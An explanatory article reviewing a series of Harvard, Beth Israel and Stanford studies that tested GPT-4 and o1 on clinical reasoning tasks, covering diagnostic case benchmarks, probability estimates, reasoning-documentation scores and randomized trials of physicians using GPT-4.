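# How a Harvard and Beth Israel team tested AI on clinical reasoning, from GPT-4 to the 2026 Science paper on o1

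## Who did this research, and what were they trying to measure?

Between 2023 and 2026, a group of physicians and computer scientists, most of them at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Harvard Medical School and Stanford University, tested OpenAI's large language models on the reasoning doctors use to diagnose and treat patients. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that answers written prompts in writing. The group started with GPT-4. *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023) tested it on difficult published cases. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) tested its estimates of how likely various diseases were. *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared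 With Physicians* (2024), led by Stephanie Cabral, then a resident at Beth Israel, compared its written reasoning with that of doctors. Next, the group ran two randomized trials in which doctors worked with GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) studied diagnosis, and *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, also led by Goh, studied decisions about what to do for the patient. The group then gave cases from all five studies to o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model that works through a problem step by step before answering. The results appeared in December 2024 in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), a preprint, meaning a paper posted before a journal has reviewed it. A second version, dated 19 May 2025, added real patients from Beth Israel's emergency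 department, this time with the full o1 model. The final paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), came out in *Science* on 30 April 2026.

| Date | Study | Model | Cases | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Kanjee and colleagues, *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* | GPT-4 | 70 difficult published cases | None |
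| December 2023 | Rodman and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* | GPT-4 | 5 short cases on probability | 553 practitioners, surveyed in 2018 and 2019 |
| April 2024 | *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* | GPT-4 | 20 teaching cases in four stages | 21 attending physicians (fully trained) and 18 residents (still in specialist training) |
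| October 2024 | Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | GPT-4 | 6 unpublished "landmark" cases | 50 physicians, half of them with GPT-4 |
| 2024 (preprint), 2025 (*Nature Medicine*) | *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | GPT-4 | 5 "Grey Matters" cases on management | 92 physicians, half of them with GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | Brodeur and colleagues, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, first version | o1-preview | 143 published cases, plus the teaching, landmark, Grey Matters and probability cases above | Historical controls |
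| May 2025 | The same preprint, second version | o1-preview; o1 for the emergency cases | Adds emergency department patients | Adds attending physicians |
| April 2026 | Brodeur and colleagues, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* | o1-preview; o1 and GPT-4o for the emergency cases | The five earlier sets and 76 emergency patients | Historical controls; two attending physicians for the emergency cases |

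A historical control is a comparison group whose answers come from an earlier study. So outside the emergency department, the researchers didn't ask doctors to work through the cases for a new comparison with o1-preview.

### The people and their institutions

Adam Rodman's name appears on almost all of this work. Rodman is a general internist at Beth Israel, an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School, and director of AI programs at Beth Israel's Shapiro Center for Education and Research, according to Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* Rodman's background in medical education may explain why the group tended to grade software with scales others had built for grading doctors.

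Zahir Kanjee, also a physician at Beth Israel, led the 2023 study of published cases, and he and Rodman later scored o1-preview's answers to the same kind of case. Peter Brodeur, a clinical fellow at the hospital, and Thomas Buckley, a doctoral student at Harvard, share first authorship of the preprint and the *Science* paper. Buckley came from computer science (the 2023 probability study lists him at the University of Massachusetts Amherst), and his name is on the public archive of the analysis code. Arjun Manrai, of Harvard's Department of Biomedical Informatics, and Rodman supervised the o1 work and obtained the funding. Brodeur, Buckley, Manrai and Rodman conceived the study and did the analyses, according to the *Science* paper.

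Stanford contributed the randomized trials. Ethan Goh and Jonathan Chen were two of the four physicians who picked the six landmark cases, and their team recruited doctors through email lists at Stanford, Beth Israel and the University of Virginia. Two of the five case sets later used to test o1-preview came from those trials, along with their grading rubrics and doctors' scores. Daniel Morgan at the University of Maryland had led the survey of 553 practitioners used in the probability comparison. The teaching cases came from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patient encounters owned by the Massachusetts Medical Society, which employs another co-author, Raja-Elie Abdulnour.

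Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who also has a post at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, is an author of the landmark-case trial, the preprint and the *Science* paper. His particular contribution is harder to determine, because the statement in *Science* credits him, like every other author, with interpreting the results and helping to write the paper. The same page lists his employment at Microsoft and Rodman's position as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind as competing interests.

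Rodman, Kanjee, Goh, Chen and Horvitz co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the paper on the 50-physician trial. The 25 authors in *Science* also include doctors from Minnesota, Maryland and Alberta. Press accounts tend to credit one university, which is fair but incomplete. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* describes the *Science* paper as Harvard-led, with collaborators at Stanford, while Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?* presents the trial as the work of Stanford researchers.

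### Clinical reasoning and its parts

The group wanted to measure clinical reasoning. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues define this as the critical thinking physicians use to gather and combine clinical data so they can diagnose and manage medical problems. No single test covers all of that, so the group tested several parts separately.

One part of clinical reasoning is making a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness. A good list has the right disease on it, preferably near the top. It should also include the cannot-miss diagnoses, conditions so dangerous that a doctor must consider them even if they are unlikely. Most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack, but leaving heart attack off the list is a mistake even if the patient turns out to have something else. The group graded the lists for published cases with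 the Bond score, which runs from 0 (nothing on the list is close) to 5 (the list includes the exact diagnosis).

Putting the list in order requires estimating probabilities before a test and again after the result. People find the second step hard. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a positive result means only a 2% chance of disease. Similarly, in the breast cancer case that Rodman and colleagues gave to GPT-4, the reference probability was 0.2 to 0.3% before the test and only 3 to 9% after a positive result.

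Doctors must also justify their judgement in writing, so that a colleague reading the chart can follow it. "There are multiple steps behind a diagnosis," Rodman told Mitchell (2024), a writer for the hospital, in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*. The teaching cases therefore release their information in four stages: the complaint and vital signs at triage, further questions to the patient, the physical examination, and tests and imaging. At each stage the doctor or the model writes a differential and justifies it. Graders then apply the R-IDEA score, a validated 10-point scale for how well a written note displays clinical reasoning. Because the scale measures how the reasoning is presented, a clear and orderly note can score well even if it argues for the wrong disease.

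The remaining part is deciding what to do, which for the published cases meant naming the next diagnostic test. The Grey Matters cases test what doctors call management reasoning, which also covers treatment and questions such as how to approach a conversation about the end of life. Brodeur told Harvard Magazine that management is probably the more complex task, because it depends on both the patient's situation and the objective features of the case. It is also harder to mark, because a published case has a confirmed diagnosis to check against, while the Grey Matters rubrics are based on a consensus among 25 physician experts.

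All of these tests use text, so they leave out much of what a doctor does. Rodman himself told Narang that a physician in the room also examines the patient, hears the hesitation in a voice, phones other people and investigates. He thinks LLMs are very good at integrating information that a physician has already curated but "not at all good" at those other parts of diagnosis, which he considers just as important.

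### Why hard cases became the test

Attempts to formalize this kind of reasoning go back to the first years of medical computing. *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) used logic, probability and value theory to explain how physicians think. It appeared in *Science*, which published the o1 paper almost 67 years later. A 1999 commentary by Fieschi and Gouvernet, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, set out the three steps of Ledley and Lusted's model.

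The physician begins by working out which diagnoses are possible at all. Ledley and Lusted wrote this as a formula of symbolic logic, E → (G → f): given medical knowledge E, the patient's findings G imply the diagnosis f, and the task is to find the f that satisfies the formula. Next the physician ranks the possibilities with Bayes' formula,

P(f | G) = P(G | f) × P(f) / P(G),

which is the arithmetic of the 1,000 people above in general form. The term P(G | f), how often patients with the disease show these findings, is the sort of thing a textbook contains. P(f), how common the disease is among a doctor's patients, changes with the place and the season, and each practitioner has to estimate it and keep it up to date. Last comes the choice of action. The best action is the one with the highest expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

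The 1959 model includes listing, estimating and acting, as well as a reason for using hard cases. According to Fieschi and Gouvernet, Ledley and Lusted stressed that most errors come from leaving the right disease off the list. An easy case won't expose that error, because everyone thinks of the right disease. This is an inference about their motive, since Brodeur and colleagues state in *Science* only that the two men advocated case-based benchmarks and that the standard has held ever since.

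The usual benchmark became the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each describes a real patient at Massachusetts General Hospital, follows an expert discussant's reasoning through the possible diagnoses, and ends with a final diagnosis from pathology. To test a program, researchers give it the text up to the point where the discussant begins, then compare its list of diagnoses with the confirmed one. The answers can be obscure. In the 2023 study, one patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, and another had inflammation of the brain due to Behçet disease. Manrai described the cases to reporters as full of "arcane or distracting matter". Researchers had already tested Bayesian programs, rule-based systems and online symptom checkers on CPCs, so a new model's score can be compared with decades of earlier ones, though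 rarely on the same set of cases.

CPCs have a weakness too. Kanjee and colleagues acknowledged in their first paper that the conferences are diagnostic puzzles, and they asked for studies with data from real patient encounters. Fieschi and Gouvernet had made a similar complaint about the 1959 model, in which all the observations are available at once and nobody has to decide what to look for. In a CPC, somebody has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written everything up. The group tried to avoid that editing by taking its emergency department cases straight from the health record.

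### The case against multiple-choice exams

By 2023, LLMs were already scoring well on medical licensing exams. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues gave several reasons for needing a harder test. So many models had done well on these exams that the scores no longer separated them. A growing literature also suggested that models pick up on the wording of the questions, and so become "good test takers" without reasoning as a doctor would. The exam format also differs greatly from practice, where a doctor revises the differential as new data come in and has to make consequential decisions under uncertainty.

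Multiple-choice questions also cannot test for the omissions that worried Ledley and Lusted, because a candidate who would never have thought of the right answer still sees it on the page.

Open-ended cases take far more work to grade than multiple-choice questions. A computer can grade thousands of multiple-choice answers in seconds, but in these studies two physicians had to read each differential or management plan, and the researchers needed a way to settle disagreements between them. According to the preprint, grading management cases is too laborious for rapid evaluation, which helps to explain why some sets have only five or six cases.

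The group's second complaint about earlier work was that most studies of LLMs in diagnosis and management did not compare them with doctors. Brodeur and colleagues thought this excusable while programs performed poorly, but once models do well, a score alone does not show whether a doctor would have done better. Their own first study, in 2023, also lacked a comparison with doctors.

### GPT-4, o1-preview and o1

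An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and it writes an answer by predicting one small piece of text at a time. GPT-4 starts on its answer straight away unless the user asks it to set out its reasoning first, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI built that step into o1-preview, which it released on 12 September 2024. The model generates a chain of intermediate steps before it replies, so it spends more computing time on each question. The full version, o1, followed in December 2024.

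The models also differ in how recent their training data is. Most of GPT-4's ended in September 2021, and o1-preview's ended in October 2023. If o1-preview does better than GPT-4 on a case, these studies cannot show whether the cause is its step-by-step method, its newer data, or another change OpenAI made between the two.

The output is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Rodman and colleagues therefore ran each probability question 100 times through GPT-4, and Goh and colleagues ran the landmark cases three times. The o1-preview model answered the same landmark cases once.

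According to the *Science* paper, o1 diagnosed the emergency patients, as did GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4 without the built-in reasoning step. Harvard Magazine names o1-preview instead of o1. All the other o1-series results in the paper come from o1-preview, which OpenAI had already replaced with newer models such as o3 by the time the paper appeared, as the authors note among their limitations.

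## How well did GPT-4 diagnose published cases and explain its reasoning?

Kanjee and colleagues wrote a prompt that explained how a clinicopathological conference works and asked for a differential diagnosis ranked by probability. They refined the prompt on the first seven conferences of 2023. For the test, they took 80 conferences from January 2021 to December 2022 and dropped ten, four because they posed no diagnostic puzzle and six because they were too long for a single chat. They pasted each of the remaining 70 into a new chat so that nothing from one case could carry over to the next.

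GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 27 of 70 cases (39%). The team had chosen this measure in advance as its main outcome. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on GPT-4's list in 45 cases (64%). The lists averaged nine entries, and when the correct diagnosis was included, its average position was 2.5.

The team chose recent cases so that few of the answers would be in GPT-4's training data, but some cases came out before its main cutoff in September 2021.

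### The Bond score

Counting only exact matches gives a close diagnosis no more credit than one that is far off, so the team also graded each list with the Bond score. The score comes from *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012), which compared four older diagnostic programs. Kanjee and colleagues published an example of each level of the score.

| Bond score | What the list contains | Confirmed diagnosis | GPT-4's first suggestion |
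|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | Something very close | Inflammation of the heart muscle from *Listeria* infection | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* infection | Streptococcal skin infection |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Brain inflammation related to cerebral amyloid angiopathy | Autoimmune encephalitis |
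| 0 | Nothing close | Anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease | Valley fever, a fungal infection |

The scale has no score of 1. The order and length of the list also don't affect the score, so a list gets a 5 whether the right disease is first or tenth.

Scores below 5 depend on judgement. In the *Listeria* case, six of GPT-4's ten suggestions were forms of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), and the graders called that very close, although none named the bacterium. In the dermatomyositis case, the list included lupus and other autoimmune diseases below Valley fever, but the graders gave it 0. Kanjee and Crowe scored every list independently and gave the same score to 46 of the 70 (66%), and Rodman settled the rest. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The authors call this moderate. The median score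 was 5 and the mean was 4.2.

The later papers give a different figure for the same 70 cases. In the December 2024 preprint, Brodeur and colleagues credit GPT-4 with 72.9% for the same answers as in 2023, because they count any list that scored 4 or 5 as "exact or very close". That is 51 cases, 45 with the exact diagnosis on the list and six with something very close.

It is not clear that GPT-4's 64% was an advance on older software. Kanjee and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which two diagnostic programs found the right answer in 58% to 68% of conference cases, though its graders marked each result only as useful or not useful. They also compare GPT-4's mean score of 4.2 on the Bond scale with 3.8 for an earlier version of one of those programs. Bond and colleagues report a lower mean, 3.45, for each of the two best programs, Isabel and DXplain, but their 20 test cases came partly from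 a self-assessment course for doctors. No two of these studies used the same set of cases, so small differences between their results mean little. A more practical difference is that GPT-4 took the published text unchanged, whereas medical students had to enter the findings of each case into the older programs.

The result seems repeatable. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* tested GPT-4 on 75 case records from Massachusetts General Hospital, the source of the conferences. GPT-4's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5, the previous model. The two studies' cases probably overlap, and the 68% pools four runs per case, which gives the model more chances. Still, two teams using different prompts both found that GPT-4 listed the correct diagnosis in about two thirds of cases.

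Kanjee and colleagues thought they had probably underestimated the model, because their protocol left some important diagnostic information out of the prompt.

### Estimating the probability of disease

The conferences tested whether GPT-4 could rank diseases, but not whether the probabilities behind a ranking were accurate. To test that, Rodman and colleagues used an existing survey of clinicians. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, gave a paper questionnaire to primary care clinicians in seven US states and Washington, D.C. Of the 723 they invited, 553 answered every question: 290 residents, 202 attending physicians, and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Brodeur and colleagues later described this sample as nationally representative, which is generous given that Morgan's team recruited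 through group practices and residency programs and more than half of the respondents were still in training.

Four of the questions described a patient and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A fifth question gave made-up numbers for an unnamed disease. A panel of physicians derived the reference answers from systematic reviews and other published studies. In October 2023 Rodman and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4, with a prompt designed to make it give a specific number. The table gives the median estimates in percent.

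| Disease and test | Before the test: reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | After a positive result: reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42 | 80 | 72 | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1 | 3–9 | 50 | 8 |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart), exercise stress test | 1–4 | 10 | 3 | 2–11 | 70 | 69 |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 0–1 | 20 | 26 | 0–8 | 80 | 90 |
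| Unnamed disease, hypothetical test | Given in the question | – | – | 2 | 95 | 2 |

The clinicians' medians were too high in every row. GPT-4's were usually lower and closer to the reference, but three of its five medians after a positive result were still far too high.

The stress test is a good case for working out what a right answer looks like. The patient is a 43-year-old woman with atypical chest pain, a normal electrocardiogram and no risk factors. Bayes' formula is easiest to use here with odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

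odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For a positive exercise stress test, Morgan's panel put it between 2.03 and 2.65, so a positive result is fairly weak evidence.

GPT-4's median estimate before the test was 3%, which is within the reference range. That equals odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or 0.031. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.65 gives odds of 0.082, which is a probability of 0.082 ÷ 1.082, or 7.6%. With the lower ratio of 2.03, the probability is about 6%. An estimate of 3% should therefore rise to between 6% and 8% after the test, but GPT-4's median rose to 69%.

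To get from 3% to 69%, a positive result would need a likelihood ratio of about 70. Morgan and colleagues did the same sum for their respondents and found that the median answer implied a ratio of 21, also much too high. So GPT-4 began closer to the truth than the clinicians did, and then overreacted to the test even more. (These are medians over 100 runs, so individual runs will have differed.)

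GPT-4 also misjudged a negative stress test. The result should have made disease less likely, but GPT-4's median estimate rose from 3% to 5%, while the clinicians' fell from 10% to 5%. The clinicians made a similar mistake with the mammogram, where their median estimate was 5% both before the test and after a negative result.

GPT-4 still counted as more accurate than the clinicians on the negative stress test because Rodman and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between each answer and the reference. By that measure, GPT-4 did better than the clinicians on every estimate before a test and after a negative result. But widely scattered answers raise this average, and answers from 553 people with different training will vary more than those from 100 runs of one program. Before the urine culture, for example, GPT-4's median of 26% was further from the reference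 than the clinicians' 20%, yet its average error was smaller (26 percentage points against 32). Rodman and colleagues thought GPT-4's narrower spread was the likely explanation.

After a positive result, GPT-4's estimates had less error than the clinicians' in two cases, about the same in two and more in one. One of the two successes, the mammogram case, was partly luck, because GPT-4 overestimated the risk before the test and then underestimated how much a positive result should raise it. Brodeur and colleagues later gave its median estimate before the mammogram more precisely, as 1.4%, several times the reference figure. With the panel's likelihood ratios for a mammogram, 13 to 33, a positive result should have raised that to between 16% and 32%. GPT-4's median after the positive result was 8%, which fell inside the reference range.

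GPT-4 did worst on a case that the question mislabeled. A 65-year-old man had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. This is asymptomatic bacteriuria, bacteria in the urine without an infection that needs treating, but the question called it a urinary tract infection. GPT-4's answers were consistent with that label, and its median estimate after a positive culture was 90%, when the reference was 8% at most. Some clinicians noticed the problem, but many also accepted the label, and 71% of them said they would prescribe antibiotics after a positive culture.

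GPT-4's other success was the question about the unnamed disease, the calculation with 1,000 people from the previous section. It answered 2% almost every time, while the clinicians' median was 95%. That question gives how common the disease is and how good the test is, while the other questions leave the respondent to supply both. GPT-4 could evidently apply the formula to numbers it had been given, but it had trouble knowing, or using, how much a real test should change the estimate. Rodman and colleagues said it was unclear why the model did worse after positive results, and noted that they had tried only one simple style of prompt.

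### Explaining the reasoning in writing

Most patients are unlike those in the conferences. Rodman said in Healio's *Q&A* (2024) that doctors don't spend their days solving "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases. Much of their thinking goes into sorting through conflicting information and weighing a dangerous possibility, such as a heart attack, against a common one, such as acid reflux. Rodman wanted to test LLMs on that kind of work.

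*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* used more ordinary cases. The virtual patients, from NEJM Healer, had sore throats, headaches, coughs, breathlessness, or pain in the abdomen, chest or joints, according to Rheumatology Republic's *ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning*. Each of the 39 doctors received one case at random and worked through its four stages. GPT-4 did all 20 cases in August 2023. The doctors and GPT-4 had the same instructions, which stated that the purpose was to evaluate their clinical reasoning and asked for a differential diagnosis and a one-sentence summary at each stage.

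Graders who did not know whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written an answer then applied the R-IDEA score. Its ten points cover four domains:

- **Interpretive summary (0 to 4 points):** a short statement of who the patient is and what matters in the case.
- **Differential diagnosis (0 to 2):** a list of specific diseases in an explicit order of priority. A category such as "cardiac" doesn't count as a specific disease.
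- **Explanation of the lead diagnosis (0 to 2):** the evidence for the first choice.
- **Alternative diagnoses (0 to 2):** the reasoning about the other candidates.

In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) later wrote rules for a computer to score the second domain. The rules illustrate how mechanical this scoring can be. A note with fewer than two distinct diagnoses scores 0, a note with two diagnoses and some wording that ranks them scores 2, and anything in between scores 1.

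One of the cases Rheumatology Republic reprinted is about a 21-year-old wrestler with six weeks of pain in one knee. At the first stage, GPT-4 listed six conditions, from patellofemoral pain syndrome (runner's knee) to early osteoarthritis, and wrote a few sentences about each. The doctor wrote that the information was very limited and the differential "still extremely broad", and suggested a musculoskeletal or infectious cause, such as Lyme disease. The doctor's note looks weaker on the R-IDEA scale because it mostly names categories and doesn't rank them, but it included Lyme disease, which GPT-4 had not listed. After later stages revealed a rash, a camping trip and an inflamed joint, GPT-4 moved Lyme arthritis to the top of its list.

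GPT-4's median R-IDEA score was 10 out of 10, compared with 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents. The middle half of GPT-4's scores ran from 9 to 10, while the attendings' ran from 6 to 10 and the residents' from 4 to 9. The researchers also estimated each group's chance of a high score, defined as 8 or more. Healio reports that this was 99% for GPT-4, 76% for attendings and 56% for residents. The estimates for the doctors are imprecise because each doctor saw only one case, and the 95% confidence intervals are 51% to 100% for attendings and 23% to 90% for residents. The differences between GPT-4 and both groups of doctors were statistically significant, but the difference between attendings and residents was not, according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024).

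Brodeur and colleagues later counted 47 perfect scores in GPT-4's 80 responses, 28 in the attendings' 80, and 16 among the residents' responses. The preprint also gives the residents' total as 80 responses, but 18 residents at four stages each would make 72, and the total of 312 scores in the preprint's chart implies the same.

It is hard to know how much of GPT-4's lead came from better reasoning and how much from writing more. Daniel Restrepo of Massachusetts General Hospital, a co-author, said in Mass General Brigham's *Head-to-Head Comparisons of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Internal Medicine Physicians* that a central limitation was that the metric "rewarded verbosity" and GPT-4 wrote more. He said experts in clinical reasoning tend to include fewer features of a case but choose more telling ones. The doctor who wrote three careful sentences about the wrestler's knee may have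 lost points for brevity that a colleague would appreciate. The difference in style probably also let graders sometimes tell whether GPT-4 or a doctor had written an answer.

Later evidence confirms that a high R-IDEA score does not guarantee a right answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied an adapted version of the scale to 17 newer models. Models with better scores tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.56), but GPT-OSS 120B averaged 8.90 on the scale with a below-median accuracy of 56.4%.

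### Incorrect reasoning and cannot-miss diagnoses

Because the scale gives points for showing reasoning, the researchers checked separately for incorrect reasoning. They found some in 11 of GPT-4's responses (13.8%), 10 of the attendings' (12.5%) and 2 of the residents' (2.8%). GPT-4's rate was significantly higher than the residents' but not the attendings'. A subheading in the hospital's announcement, by Mitchell, says the AI was "just plain wrong" significantly more often, but the announcement specifies only further down that the comparison is with residents. The residents' rate was unusually low compared with the other two. One possible reason is that residents wrote less and so had fewer chances to make a mistake, but the published accounts don't establish whether this is the cause.

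Rheumatology Republic lists several of GPT-4's errors. For a 71-year-old woman with diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel, GPT-4 said that an ectopic pregnancy was extremely unlikely at her age but should not be dismissed without investigation. It also treated a recent trip to Texas as a possible reason for a gastrointestinal infection.

Other mistakes were about medicine itself. GPT-4 rated a heart attack or unstable angina as slightly less likely because the patient lacked three kinds of breathlessness, but those are signs of heart failure. It also gave swollen neck veins as a reason to consider venous insufficiency, a problem of the leg veins that doesn't usually make neck veins swell.

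Rodman told Healio that all the errors were minor, some so minor that listing them looked like "serious nitpicking". That seems fair for the mistake about Texas, but the one about breathlessness is more worrying because it bears on a dangerous diagnosis and sounds plausible enough that a hurried reader might well accept it. Rodman also found GPT-4's answers a bit unfocused and sometimes too general, although he thought it almost always picked out the pertinent facts.

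GPT-4 had no clear advantage in listing dangerous "cannot-miss" diagnoses. Three attending internists checked a list of these for each case, and the researchers looked at how many appeared in the differential at triage. Forgetting a diagnosis can do the most harm at this stage, because nobody will order a test for it. GPT-4 and the residents each included 67%, although GPT-4's answers were longer, and the attendings included 50%. None of the differences was significant. Two of the 20 cases had no cannot-miss diagnosis, so the comparison covered only 18 responses from GPT-4, 18 from attendings and 16 from residents.

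All three groups were also about equally accurate in their diagnoses. So GPT-4's clear advantage was in how it presented its reasoning, on cases that experts had written and organized for teaching.

### Materials for the next model

The group could later test o1-preview on all this material without writing new cases. Brodeur and colleagues adapted the prompt from the 2023 study of published conferences and kept the Bond score. They used the same 70 cases for a direct comparison with GPT-4 and added 73 others. The 2023 study had no doctors' answers for them to reuse.

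The probability study provided five questions with reference answers, a procedure of running each question 100 times, and estimates from GPT-4 and the clinicians for comparison.

The NEJM Healer study contributed the most to the o1-preview preprint. It provided 20 cases in four stages, a prompt, the R-IDEA scale, lists of cannot-miss diagnoses, and scores for GPT-4, attendings and residents. Rodman told Rheumatology Republic that the team made its data open because it saw the study as a kind of Turing test, comparing machine and human answers. Evelyn Bin Ling and Priyank Jain, two physicians who were not authors on the Healer study, scored o1-preview's responses for the preprint.

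GPT-4's median R-IDEA score was already the maximum of 10, so a better model could not raise it. That may be why Brodeur and colleagues compared how often each group scored a 10, which o1-preview did in 78 of 80 responses.

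## Did doctors reason better when they could use GPT-4?

The studies described so far tested GPT-4 on its own, but in a hospital, a doctor would read its answers and decide what to do with them. The two randomized trials run with Stanford tested this by giving half of the doctors access to GPT-4. Access made no measurable difference to their diagnosis scores and raised their management scores by a few points. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored well above the doctors who were using it. The researchers had not expected this and have offered several explanations.

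### The diagnosis trial

Goh and colleagues recruited 26 attendings and 24 residents, most of them in internal medicine, with a median of three years in practice. The doctors took part in one-hour sessions, usually by video, between 29 November and 29 December 2023. All could use their normal resources, such as Google or UpToDate, a reference work for clinicians. Half also got an account for ChatGPT Plus, which ran GPT-4, but no training in writing prompts. The researchers asked everyone to finish as many of six cases as they could, but to put quality first.

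The cases came from *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), which compared the programs Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR using 105 difficult case summaries that ten expert clinicians had written about actual patients. Researchers have kept the cases unpublished so that they can test people who have never seen them. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* article, notes that GPT-4 therefore could not have trained on them.

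Four physicians each read at least 50 of the 105 cases and agreed on a shortlist. They left out extremely rare diseases and simple cases with few plausible diagnoses. Nobody in the pilot tests finished more than six cases in an hour, so the trial used six. The team also modernized the laboratory reports and replaced terms that would give the answer away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to "purple, red, lacy rash".

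The investigators have released one of the six cases as an illustration. A 76-year-old man has severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon and gave him a blood thinner for 48 hours. He feels feverish and tired, he has become anemic, and his kidneys are not clearing waste products from his blood. The diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off an artery wall and block other blood vessels.

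For each case, the doctors filled in a grid adapted from structured reflection, a teaching method that makes a doctor write down the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. The grid earned points as follows:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | Up to 1 for each |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 0 to 2 for each |
| Findings that count against each diagnosis | 0 to 2 for each |
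| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or less specific one |
| Next steps, such as tests | Up to 2 |

That makes 19 points, the total given in a later trial with the same rubric. Brodeur and colleagues describe the last item as up to two points for each of three steps, which would make 23. Fifteen of the 19 points are for listing three diagnoses and arguing for and against them, and only two are for the final diagnosis. A doctor who recognized cholesterol embolism at once, ordered the right tests and wrote nothing else would score 5 out of 19, or 26%. Sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis could still earn points. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing who had written it, and conferred if their scores differed by more than 10%.

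The doctors completed 244 cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the gap was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 may therefore have raised scores by several points or lowered them slightly. The team had designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The odds of getting the final diagnosis right were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but this result was also inconclusive, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

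The doctors with GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for the others. After adjustment, they were 82 seconds faster, but the confidence interval ran from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. Stanford HAI reported this as a saving of more than a minute per case and quoted Goh as saying that the time saved could by itself justify using LLMs. According to the paper, however, the data did not confirm any difference in time.

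To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers wrote and refined a prompt, then ran each case three times. The graders scored these answers along with the doctors', again without knowing the source. GPT-4's median score was 92%, and its adjusted lead over doctors who worked without it was 16 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The interval is wide partly because there were only 18 answers, all from one model. Rodman told the *New York Times*, "I was shocked."

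Under the rubric, most of GPT-4's 92% score reflects how fully it set out the evidence, so the figure is not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly.

### The management trial

The second trial started a day after the first and ran until 21 April 2024. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 92 doctors, including 67 attendings, and gave half the group access to GPT-4. Each session again lasted an hour, but now covered up to five cases. The doctors got basic instruction in using the system and had live technical support.

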